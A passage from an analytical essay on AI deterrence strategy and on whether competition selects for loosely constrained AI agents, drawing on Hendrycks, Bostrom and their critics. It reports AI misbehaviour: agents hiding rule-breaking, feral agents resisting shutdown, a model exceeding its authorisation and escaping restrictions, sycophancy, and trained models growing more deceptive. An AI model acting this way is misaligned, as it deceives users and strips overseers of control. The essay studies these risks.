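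Finally, deterrence could persuade states to accept inspection. Wary governments won't agree to halt development if they can't detect cheating, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that they will hurry to build the means of detection without a strong reason. The threat of sabotage gives them one, because a state that lets its rivals inspect its work can avoid an attack based on a mistaken suspicion. The tools would include chip location verification and AI-assisted inspections of datacentres. With these, states could enforce narrower limits than a ban on recursion.

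If all this worked, several states could eventually supervise a slow recursion together. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that rivals would block a recursion unless the terms were more agreeable to them, such as a clear plan to share the benefits or a multilateral project, and that this would come much later. On this hopeful view, countries would by then have had years to work out how to hold agents responsible.

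The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give this argument some independent support, although they are undecided about MAIM. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They argue that racing to build it isn't in any country's interest, even the likely winner's. One of the catastrophic risks they list is very close to erosion of control. It could happen even if each AI did what its user wanted, so solving the technical problem of making AIs follow instructions wouldn't prevent it. The remedy is partly social, and that part is slow because legislatures take time to deliberate and institutions take time to adjust, and improvements in AI don't speed up either process much.

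They make a similar argument about technical safety work. If a race doubles the pace of AI development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems, so they know less when the next one arrives. The same would apply to a regulator trying to learn from accidents involving agents.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice between racing and holding back as a game between two states, in which only the order of the payoffs matters. They start with payoffs that reflect the case for racing and revise them as their argument goes on.

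| Payoff to a state | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With deterrence and cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the bottom row, a state does best when both hold back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. Each state therefore needs assurance that the other will hold back, which inspection could provide. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

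The players in this game are states. Two insurance companies choosing between a strict agent and a loose one play a separate game, and their payoffs may still look like the top row after their governments have reached the bottom one. Deterrence can remove a reason for governments not to intervene in the companies' game. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed some AI regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, on the ground that they would hurt the United States in its race with China. That argument would be somewhat weaker if the race were less frightening.

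### Whether anyone would use the time

Extra years help only if governments use them. The two-design example roughly shows how much this matters. Suppose deterrence delays a recursion from year three to year eight, and legislators need four years to introduce a penalty that cuts the spread of loose designs by 12%.

| Case | Share of loose designs when the recursion starts |
|---|---|
| Recursion in year 3, no penalty | 14% and rising |
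| Recursion in year 8, no penalty | 53% and rising |
| Recursion in year 8, penalty from year 4 | 13% and falling |

Delay has some value even without the penalty, because loose designs take 7.7 years to reach half the market instead of a little over three. But they still reach it, and the recursion then begins in a world that already depends on them. With the penalty, the delay changes the outcome. If the penalty kept working once generations lasted a day, loose designs' market share would fall to about 5% within a month of the recursion starting. That is a big assumption, because courts and insurers take months to act. A joint, deliberately slow recursion would make it easier to satisfy.

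The record so far gives little reason to expect governments to hurry to regulate. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes US and Chinese policy as tending towards acceleration, with few limits on developing the most advanced models. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, still described the Trump administration as determined to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Hendrycks doesn't expect AI companies to stop voluntarily either. He told Frazier and colleagues that he assumes they will compete as fast as they can. The US and Chinese policies took shape without a settled deterrence regime, so they don't prove that governments would waste the time such a regime gave them. But anyone who expects governments to use that time to regulate has to explain what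 would change.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that deterrence and cooperation could each make the other more valuable. Deterrence would add years, and cooperation would increase the progress made in each year. Total progress would be roughly the product of the two, so adding years hardly helps if progress per year is close to zero. They also worry that deterrence could create enough hostility to prevent most cooperation, in which case it would add years but reduce the progress made in each.

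Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that deterrence could stop progress for good. Sabotage works against large computer clusters in known places, but better algorithms and chips don't depend on any particular cluster. As these improve and developers learn to train models on scattered machines, it will eventually be possible to pass the old frontier without a giant datacentre. Hendrycks and Khoja also think of MAIM as temporary, so the disagreement is mostly about what happens when it weakens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an eventual escalation is quite plausible if rival states haven't become less threatening to each other by then.

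The same improvements affect agents below the frontier even when the frontier isn't advancing. Better algorithms make an existing level of ability cheaper, which brings in more users and more people able to modify a model. Companies would keep adapting and updating current models and copying whatever sold well. Halting superintelligence projects doesn't stop any of this, so the variety and competition behind selection among deployed agents could keep growing throughout the pause.

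Theft and imitation add to the supply. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would withstand a determined attack by a leading state. AI companies are generally at level two or three. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of a better model that they access as ordinary customers. The two philosophers use these facts to argue that no country could easily keep a decisive lead. This eases the worry about dominance but makes selection pressure harder to curb, because those who steal or imitate a model can also remove its limits.

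Generations could also shorten without anyone crossing the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish recursion from companies' current AI-assisted research. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering relies on coding agents. If AI assistance cut a generation from three months to one, loose designs would reach half the market in about two and a half years instead of 7.7. Nobody would have started a recursion, so MAIM would not have failed by its own standard, but much of the time it was supposed to provide would be lost.

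Defenders of this view can fairly reply that a pause at the frontier would at least make agents change more slowly, which would make them easier to regulate. Rules written for current agents would still fit the agents of three years later, and insurers would have time to collect enough claims to set sensible premiums. IDs and logging would also be easier to add to existing systems if those systems weren't changing so much. Deterrence could therefore help a government that is already trying to regulate agents, even if it couldn't make an unwilling one start.

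Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several risks to weigh against that help. If AI projects became secure enough to resist covert sabotage and cyberattacks, states could stop them only with missiles, and a government might bomb a datacentre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system inside. Deterrence also depends on all the important decision-makers understanding it. They cite a warning from nuclear crises that there is always someone who doesn't get the word. They worry that states preparing to hold off a powerful rival would want AIs that seek power, though they concede that states might build those anyway. They don't reject deterrence on these grounds, because a race also raises the risk of nuclear war, and they can't tell which risk is greater.

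Threats may not be the only way to gain time for domestic law. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats to attack. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States should prioritize both unilateral and cooperative safety work and avoid provoking a race. If they are right about China, the United States could make developers liable for their agents, or require insurance, without waiting for a deterrence regime to make that safe.

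## The view that deterrence moves competition to where agents are selected

Even if deterrence worked perfectly and states gave up the race to superintelligence, they would still be rivals. Competing through their armies and companies instead might strengthen the selection pressure Hendrycks warned about.

Critics can take most steps of the argument from the 2023 paper or the 2025 strategy, but they have to supply the last two themselves.

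| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Fierce economic or international competition makes selection among AI agents intense | 2023 paper |
| Under that pressure, companies and armies favour loosely constrained agents | 2023 paper |
| Threats of sabotage stop states from seeking a strategic monopoly, but rivalry continues | 2025 strategy |
| States should compete in chips, drones and the adoption of AI | 2025 strategy |
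| Closing off the race to superintelligence makes the other contests fiercer | Inference |
| The extra pressure changes which agents companies and armies choose | Inference |

The argument depends on its inferences. Someone could accept the first four steps and still think that deterrence doesn't affect selection, because the other contests might be just as intense without deterrence.

### What states would compete in

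In the 2025 Center for AI Safety strategy, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that superpowers channel their competition into chip production and drone manufacturing. The suggestion comes up in a passage about theft, where they think AI companies could not plausibly keep their model weights from a rival superpower. Trying would take years and drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would settle for security good enough to stop terrorists and disloyal insiders.

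Since theft makes a lead in models hard to keep, a state would get ahead by running more copies or by using them better. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a country's economic power to depend on how many AI chips it has, because chips let it turn money into a workforce of agents. They also argue that use matters, noting that Britain fielded the first tanks in the First World War but Germany adopted them more systematically in the Second.

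Competition over chips does little to select among agents directly. The Center for AI Safety strategy calls for subsidised chip factories outside Taiwan, because the world depends on Taiwan for high-end AI chips and China might invade it. Chips from the new factories would run agents equally well whether they follow rules strictly or loosely. More chips would make agents cheaper, though, so more people would use them. The strategy also proposes measuring economic strength partly by the percentage of GDP that comes from AI. A government trying to raise that percentage would have a reason to welcome every profitable agent, including those that profit by breaking rules.

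Armies do choose between agents. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider large-scale production of drones and robots nearly inevitable for any state that wants to defend itself. A remotely piloted drone fails when the enemy jams its signal. An army that loses many drones this way will start buying ones that find their targets unaided, and its enemy will copy them, even if neither side wants autonomous weapons.

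The Center for AI Safety strategy would also bring AI into command and control, the system through which commanders gather information and issue orders. It warns that human oversight could shrink to an officer clicking "accept" on whatever the AI recommends, so it calls for a person to approve severe or escalatory attacks. This could prevent a "flash war", in which automated forces retaliate against each other before anyone can intervene. The strategy says it may be less important for a person to approve every lower-level engagement, but armies would learn which agents win mostly from those engagements.

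Selection for looseness could be strongest in cyber offence. An army wants a hacking agent to break into systems without getting caught, so it is practically asking for looseness. Deterrence adds to the demand. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise states to expand their stock of cyberattacks on AI projects to avoid resorting to missiles, and they note that some of these attacks would leave few signs of intrusion. They also want AI used in cyber offence, though they don't propose that AI agents carry out the sabotage. If agents did, states would be selecting for concealment in order to enforce MAIM.

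Military hacking tools sometimes leak, so military hacking agents could affect the agents an insurance company buys. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, used a technique that hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency.

To see how much extra pressure would matter, suppose that in the two-design example a scramble to adopt AI raises the advantage of loose designs above the original 10%. As before, 5% of agents start out loose and a generation lasts three months.

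| Advantage of loose designs | Time to reach half the market, no penalty | Cut in spread needed to reverse selection | Time to reach half the market, 12% penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 years | over 9% | never |
| 15% | 5.3 years | over 13% | 62 years |
| 20% | 4.0 years | over 17% | 13.5 years |
| 30% | 2.8 years | over 23% | 5.5 years |

An advantage of 14% would outweigh the 12% penalty, so deterrence wouldn't have to intensify competition much to undo a law that was only just working. The extra pressure could also make the delay from deterrence less useful. In the earlier case of a recursion delayed until year eight with no penalty, a 20% advantage would give loose designs 95% of the market by year eight instead of 53%.

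### What Hendrycks proposed in 2023

In 2023 Hendrycks wanted to reduce competition rather than redirect it, partly because of a problem he calls goal subordination. An agent can have exactly the right goal and may still fail to achieve it because of what other agents do, sometimes because their goals conflict. In 2010, for example, the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign urging Americans to eat more cheese while the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat. An AI that delegates work to other AIs could have similar trouble, as a chief executive does when departments protect their own interests.

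Agents can also make sensible choices that add up to a result none of them wants. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that a community can become highly segregated even if all its members want some diversity. During the Cold War neither superpower wanted a nuclear war, but both kept missiles ready to launch at short notice, which made war more likely. Hendrycks concludes that giving each AI good goals isn't enough to make a population of AIs safe, and that people also need institutions to govern how agents interact.

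The most unusual institution Hendrycks proposes is an "AI Leviathan", after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate violence. Christopher Boehm argued that humans escaped rule by the strongest male because weapons let weaker people fight back and because they banded together against bullies. Hendrycks wants many cooperating AIs, with help from people, to restrain any AI that seeks too much power in the same way. Each would give up some power in exchange for protection and order. He wants developers to build the technical means for this from the start because safety is hard to add later, as with the internet, which engineers designed without much thought for security and have been patching for decades.

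Hendrycks also describes how a Leviathan could fail. It works only while no single agent is stronger than all the others combined, but power tends to concentrate. Its members might also collude against people. To prevent that, he suggests tying the AIs' spread to human wellbeing, much as corals and the algae that feed them depend on each other. He expects AIs to eventually evolve out of this dependence, because they could work more efficiently without humans.

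MAIM might both help and hinder such a Leviathan. It would preserve the rough balance of strength that a Leviathan needs by stopping any state from building one overwhelmingly powerful AI. But a worldwide Leviathan would also need American and Chinese agents to trust each other's reports and act together, and armies competing to field better agents would have good reason to keep theirs from joining.

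Hendrycks's more conventional proposal is to regulate AI as aviation is regulated, backed by cooperation between countries. He notes that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95% over two decades of strict oversight. He also cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as evidence that nations can agree to limit a danger despite their differences. Such agreements matter for selection because they let a government hold its companies to a high standard without worrying that foreign companies will undercut them. Countries could go further and develop the most advanced AI in one public project, as European states do for particle physics at CERN.

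The Center for AI Safety strategy is much less hopeful about agreements. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the hazardous abilities that would trigger it, and they expect states to break treaties unless a threat of force backs them. They mention a "CERN for AI" only briefly, as an idea that interests policymakers less than a national project does. They call their own plan the Multipolar Strategy, meaning that several strong powers coexist and none can rule the rest. It aims to stabilize progress without halting it.

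In 2023 Hendrycks wanted nations to end competitive pressures, but the 2025 strategy relies on competition to give states something else to do. The shift may reflect a judgement about what governments will accept more than a new view of selection, since the strategy still describes how competition erodes human control.

### Whether only a single authority could stop selection

Almost two decades before Hendrycks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a similar danger in *The future of human evolution* (2004). Unrestrained evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent organization while gradually eliminating every kind of being that people care about. He argued that under certain conditions the only possible remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change the fitness function of future intelligent life, meaning whatever determines which beings spread. In the two-design example,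 such a policy would push the ratio below 1 everywhere.

The policy has to be global because agents cross borders. Suppose one country enforces the 12% penalty and its neighbour enforces nothing, so loose designs eventually take over the neighbour's market. If 1% of the first country's agents in each generation are copied from the neighbour's designs, the share of loose designs in the first country settles near 31%, the same level that careless retraining produced earlier. The country could ban foreign designs, but its exporters would still compete with firms that use them, and its army would still face the neighbour's army.

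In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) named the kind of world order that could impose such a policy. A singleton has one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. It could penalise efficient but harmful agents without falling behind a rival, because it would have none.

A state that used AI to gain a lasting strategic monopoly would be a singleton, which MAIM is meant to prevent. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument could therefore say that MAIM protects states from domination by preserving the competition that makes evolution hard to control. Bostrom wrote long before MAIM was proposed, so he did not draw this conclusion himself.

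But ending this competition through a monopoly would be dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn in the Center for AI Safety strategy that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Even a well-meaning ruler could lock in bad values. Hendrycks points out that advanced AI built in the 1960s would have reflected the racist, sexist and anti-gay views common at the time, and he assumes that current norms have deep flaws too. A sole power's mistake might last forever, because there would be no other power to notice it and do better.

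A state trying to become a singleton could also destroy everyone in the attempt. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control, because they would consider defeat by a rival worse.

A monopoly would not necessarily end selection either. A world government would still have ministries and contractors, and its agents would still delegate to other agents. Hendrycks's point about conflicting goals applies to all of them. Agents that impressed their supervisors would get more work and more copies, whether or not they deserved it. A world government could more easily take the time to correct this, since no foreign competitor would gain from the delay, but its officials would have to notice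 the problem and want to fix it.

Bostrom's singleton could be a democracy or a strong set of global norms with effective means of enforcement, rather than a single dominant state. MAIM leaves room for these because its threats target unilateral bids for dominance. Bostrom's claim that only a global policy would work also depends on certain conditions. If loose designs had a small advantage, and the countries that made up most of the market enforced similar rules, those countries might manage without a world authority.

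### The stability-instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder described a related problem with nuclear deterrence in *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror* (1965). He argued that a more stable nuclear balance makes the overall balance less stable at lower levels of violence. If two states are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can attack the other's ally or seize a strip of territory with less fear of annihilation. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. If the same holds for AI, states confident that nobody will build a superintelligence will compete harder in everything short of it.

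Some events of the nuclear era fit the paradox. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly, but they backed opposing sides in Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops near the town of Kargil crossed the line that divides Kashmir, and hundreds of soldiers died in the fighting.

Other evidence doesn't fit as well. Great powers fought through smaller countries long before nuclear weapons, so the proxy wars don't show that deterrence made such wars more common. In central Europe, where the nuclear standoff was most direct, the two blocs fought no small wars, perhaps because leaders feared any clash would grow into a larger war. S. Paul Kapur, in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), explains Kargil by nearly the opposite mechanism. He argues that Pakistan acted boldly because nuclear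 escalation was a real possibility, which discouraged India from responding with its full conventional strength.

Statistical studies disagree as well. Robert Rauchhaus, in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), found that two nuclear-armed states are less likely to fight a war but more likely to have smaller disputes, as Snyder would expect. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), used methods they considered more appropriate and found no significant effect on either wars or smaller disputes. There have been few pairs of nuclear-armed states, so the data may never settle the question.

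This record is much stronger evidence that rivalry continues under deterrence than that deterrence intensifies it, and the argument about AI agents depends on the second claim.

Arms control may be a closer parallel. The 1972 SALT I agreement froze the number of launchers the superpowers had for long-range missiles but didn't limit warheads. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, so their arsenals grew rapidly during the freeze. A limit on superintelligence projects would similarly leave states free to compete over the use of AI. But the United States had begun deploying multiple warheads in 1970, so the agreement didn't start the competition over warheads.

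The paradox also depends on the upper and lower levels of conflict being fairly separate, which is less true of AI. A country that adopts AI widely gains chips and revenue that it could later use to build a superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect superpowers not to accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities, so a state that pulled far ahead through adoption might also face sabotage. Fear of sabotage could restrain adoption, much as fear of escalation may have restrained the blocs in Europe. States that were behind might also hurry to catch up.

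States would need to trust the deterrence regime before they behaved as Snyder described. If Peter Wildeford is right that AI has no clear red lines, they might not feel safe enough to shift their efforts and would compete at both levels.

If the paradox carries over to AI, the danger from selection would be greatest in the military. Small clashes and cyberattacks would become more common, and the Center for AI Safety strategy puts less weight on human approval in such engagements.

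### Whether the pressure would exist anyway

The pressures in Hendrycks's 2023 story arise without deterrence. A company delegates to AI because its competitors do, and would presumably continue if its government stopped worrying about superintelligence. Without deterrence, states might both race to superintelligence and adopt AI quickly. The relevant comparison is therefore between adoption under deterrence and adoption during an open race.

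It isn't clear whether companies would adopt agents faster under deterrence or in an open race. Under deterrence, developers could use the chips reserved for training the next frontier model to run current models instead, which would make agents cheaper and more common. But an open race also speeds adoption, because developers need paying customers to finance training and each new model gives companies a reason to replace the agents they have. If stopping the race meant that agents were replaced less often, selection might slow even if more people used them.

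Defenders of the 2025 strategy can also reply that competition doesn't have to reward harmful traits. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want agents to compete within the legal duties they propose. Some customers would pay for speed and others for thoroughness or a sense of humour. Selection would continue but act mostly on harmless traits, much as car makers compete on comfort and price while meeting the same crash standards.

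This works best where victims can go to court. A foreign ministry whose computers have been hacked can't expect much help from the courts of the country that hacked it, and soldiers can't sue the maker of an enemy drone. Governments also write the rules for companies, and might relax them if a rival's economy seemed to be growing faster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that AI will make countries rich enough to value trade with each other more and to ease tensions. That could make governments less tempted to relax the rules, but only if they share the gains widely enough that none feels it is losing.

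Much of the conflict between the two ideas comes from the strategy's advice on competitiveness, and a government could adopt MAIM without following all of that advice. It could threaten to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project and still require a person to approve every drone strike. The approval rule would put its army at a disadvantage unless the rival adopted it too. Datacentre inspections couldn't confirm that the rival had done so, because they wouldn't reveal how much freedom a drone's software has in battle. For drones, the Center for AI Safety strategy suggests crisis hotlines and routine exchanges, which could prevent misunderstandings but wouldn't limit what either side's agents may do.

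## The view that selection among deployed agents need not be harmful

The worry that rivalry will move from superintelligence projects into drones and office software depends on the assumption that fiercer competition makes agents more harmful. If it doesn't, deterrence has little to curb here. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make the fullest case against this assumption. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but they think very little follows from this about which traits will spread.

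### How Darwinian AI development is

Boudry and Friederich rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose stricter conditions Hendrycks also uses. Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. Animals with many varied offspring are a paradigm case. Empires are a marginal case, because strong ones grow and weak ones vanish but they don't clearly have offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal, because infectious ones spread but their copies don't vary. The expectation that evolved things look after themselves comes from paradigm cases, so Boudry and Friederich ask how close AI development is to one.

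| Dimension | Paradigm cases | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Accurate, with occasional random errors | Near-perfect, and the main source of variation is still unclear |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | Developers also borrow from rivals and from openly released models |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Who reproduces | Specialised cells, such as eggs and sperm | Mostly the developer's master copy, while the copies serving customers leave no successors |
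| Reason for success | The individual's own traits | Traits, but also price, marketing and existing customers |
| Direction | Nobody plans the variation or the selection | Engineers plan many changes, and people choose what to release and buy |

Boudry and Friederich don't place AI on the rows about who reproduces and why designs succeed, which apply Godfrey-Smith's dimensions in the same spirit.

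They argue that natural selection "loses traction" when developers share improvements freely, because lines of descent become mixed. This may matter less than they suggest. A technique that wins customers can spread by imitation across every company's products, and Price's equation requires only that successors resemble the designs they came from. Copying could spread loose limits on agents as quickly as good ideas.

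Boudry and Friederich put most weight on whether people direct evolution, either by planning the variations or by choosing among them. They think the choosing matters more. Even if every change to a design were random, a careful buyer would still end up with designs that suited the buyer.

### Domestication

Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions, yet most breeds are gentle, because people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly qualify, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems clearly qualify as domesticated for now. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release a successor to GPT-4, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself.

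Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's broad sense to show that AIs will evolve, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which nobody is choosing. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between blind and deliberate selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree about the biology, but they think the distinction is crucial to whether AIs become selfish.

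As they point out, domesticated doesn't mean safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army may want lethal machines. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter version for general readers, argues that even hostile states would want killer robots that obey them, not ones that turn on their makers. This is a fair reply to the fear that military competition will breed rebellious weapons, but it is less reassuring about the harm obedient weapons could do to their targets.

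The two sides also define selfishness differently. For Boudry and Friederich, a selfish AI has its own survival among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Hendrycks calls any behavior selfish if it spreads a design at others' expense. An agent that illegally dumps its employer's waste and hides the evidence is fully domesticated, because the employer chose the agent and got what he wanted. The domestication argument therefore strongly addresses the concern that agents will defy their owners, but is much weaker when loosely constrained agents harm strangers on their owners' behalf.

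### Markets that reward safety

Hendrycks would answer that a manager whose firm is struggling has little freedom to choose the gentler agent. Boudry and Friederich reply that fierce competition has often made dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power predicted that competition would erode reactor safety, but nuclear energy now causes very few deaths per unit of energy.

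Airline passengers have a strong reason to care about safety because they are on the plane, but the harm from a loosely constrained agent often falls on people who didn't buy it. Nuclear power is a closer comparison because accidents harm the neighbours, but Boudry credits its safety largely to public fear of radiation, which led to strict regulation. Boudry and Friederich argue only that competition need not erode safety if consumers prefer safe products and if regulation and liability law are strict. Preventing harm to outsiders would depend mostly on the law.

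Boudry and Friederich also consider two ways in which AI differs from aircraft and reactors. First, AI has far more uses, so regulators can't list its failures in advance. They answer that many uses bring many kinds of testing, none of which would favor a drive for dominance. Second, AI systems are opaque, even to their makers. They compare developers to the farmers who bred crops for centuries without knowing what a gene was. Some potato varieties turned out poisonous, but the farmers were still selecting deliberately.

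Tyler Cowen made a similar case in 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he co-writes. He expects people to use and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some may want ruthless AIs, but most people don't try to hire ruthless employees or research assistants. Cowen thinks the main question is how much ruthlessness people will want, and in which jobs, and that Hendrycks barely addresses it.

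Cowen's other objection comes from principal-agent theory, which studies how to pay someone whose effort you can't fully observe. If the agent doesn't mind risk, an owner can let it keep whatever it earns above a fixed fee. The agent then bears all the gains and losses from its work, so it has no reason to slack. If the agent dislikes risk, such a contract costs too much, so it will do somewhat less work than is ideal, but often still plenty. If AIs shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them, which is also a form of selection.

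Such contracts make an agent serve its owner better, but an agent that keeps its profits has more reason to cheat outsiders unless it also pays for the damage. The contracts also work only if the agent responds to pay. In the token market that Pilgrim and colleagues ran, accuracy fell even though no agent knew how it was paid.

### What the people choosing can see

Boudry and Friederich quote a passage from *On the Origin of Species* that counts partly against their argument. Darwin wrote that man can act "only on external and visible characters", whereas nature acts on every internal organ. A dog breeder notices when a dog bites, but a company that buys a sales agent sees the sales and may not learn for years that the agent misdescribed the product. Hidden misconduct that improves visible results can therefore spread through the choices of people who would reject it if they knew.

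Boudry and Friederich discuss AIs that hide selfish motives from the people selecting them. They object that an AI which schemes to survive selection must already be selfish, so the scheming can't explain where the selfishness came from. For the explanation to be Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without its designers noticing and counteracting it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

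The circularity charge succeeds against arguments about scheming machines, but misconduct can spread without scheming. The token-market agents had no memory and didn't know they could go bankrupt, so they could not scheme, yet careless designs took over. In eight of the ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. However, no designer was watching those populations, and Boudry and Friederich's argument depends on designers who watch and react.

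### Two models that OpenAI held back

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, three days after releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

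This case supports both sides. Selection by approval favored a trait that the developer didn't want, as Hendrycks would expect, and the developer then removed it, as a breeder would. But flattery is easy to spot because it appears in the answer itself, and users quickly posted examples online. They would see much less evidence if an agent quietly broke rules to get a good result.

The more relevant case is GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October public release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do. This failure is close to what makes a design loose, and OpenAI gave up a major release because of it. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny at the time, having paused some training after its agents escaped their restrictions.

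Decisions like these can reverse the spread of loose designs. In the two-design example, loose designs spread 10% faster than strict ones. If developers caught and withdrew one loose design in ten each generation, loose designs would spread at 0.99 times the rate of strict ones (1.10 × 0.9), and their share would slowly fall. With a 20% advantage, developers would have to catch more than one in six. This works only if no other seller offers a similar design to the customers who lost theirs. Two decisions by one company also don't show how often developers catch loose designs, because the designs they miss don't make the news.

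### When AIs do the choosing

People may also take a smaller part in choosing. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that counted as led by Claude. The figure covers research tasks at one company over six months and doesn't measure who decides which model gets trained further, released or retired.

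By the biologists' criterion, Claude could lead all of Anthropic's research and still be domesticated, provided that people controlled the decisions about selection. But people would increasingly base those decisions on evidence that AIs had gathered and judged, as Anthropic did when it had its models rate Claude's share of the work. They would then be selecting on even fewer visible traits than the breeders Darwin described.

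Boudry and Friederich don't think blind selection would return if AIs took over their own development. They expect that the AIs would plan it, probably with more foresight than people have ever had. They ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to a "bumbling process" of unguided evolution when it could design its successors from scratch.

AIs that chose their successors deliberately would select for whatever they valued, and people would benefit only if those values suited them. Foresight would not free AIs from competition either. An AI running a company with ruthless competitors would face the same pressure as a human manager, and might give in to it even if it fully understood the trap. Boudry and Friederich leave aside the separate argument that almost any goal gives an AI reason to preserve itself and gather resources.

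They do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AIs went feral, copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, selection could well produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. The Center for AI Safety strategy treats this as the threat of unleashed agents, which it leaves to nonproliferation.

### Experiments with competing language models

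El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. They gave two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for real political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, each of whom read two competing messages, commented on them and chose one.

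El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, checked messages about products, candidates and articles that hadn't appeared in training. The results for text feedback were:

| Task and what the checker flagged | Model | Gain in win rate against the untrained model | Flagged messages, before and after |
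|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: unsupported figures | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections: unsupported figures | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: unsupported figures | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media: unsupported figures | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% → 5.5% |

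El and Zou also measured populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behavior in the posts. Misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, the exception being Llama's social media posts. The paper calls the unsupported figures disinformation, but the checker looked only for numbers missing from the source and didn't test whether they were false.

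The paper's best-known figures, a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, appear together in its abstract. Both come from Llama, but from different training methods. The 6.3% is an increase in head-to-head preference, as the study involved no actual purchases. The 14% is a relative rise, from about 23 misleading pitches per thousand to 26.

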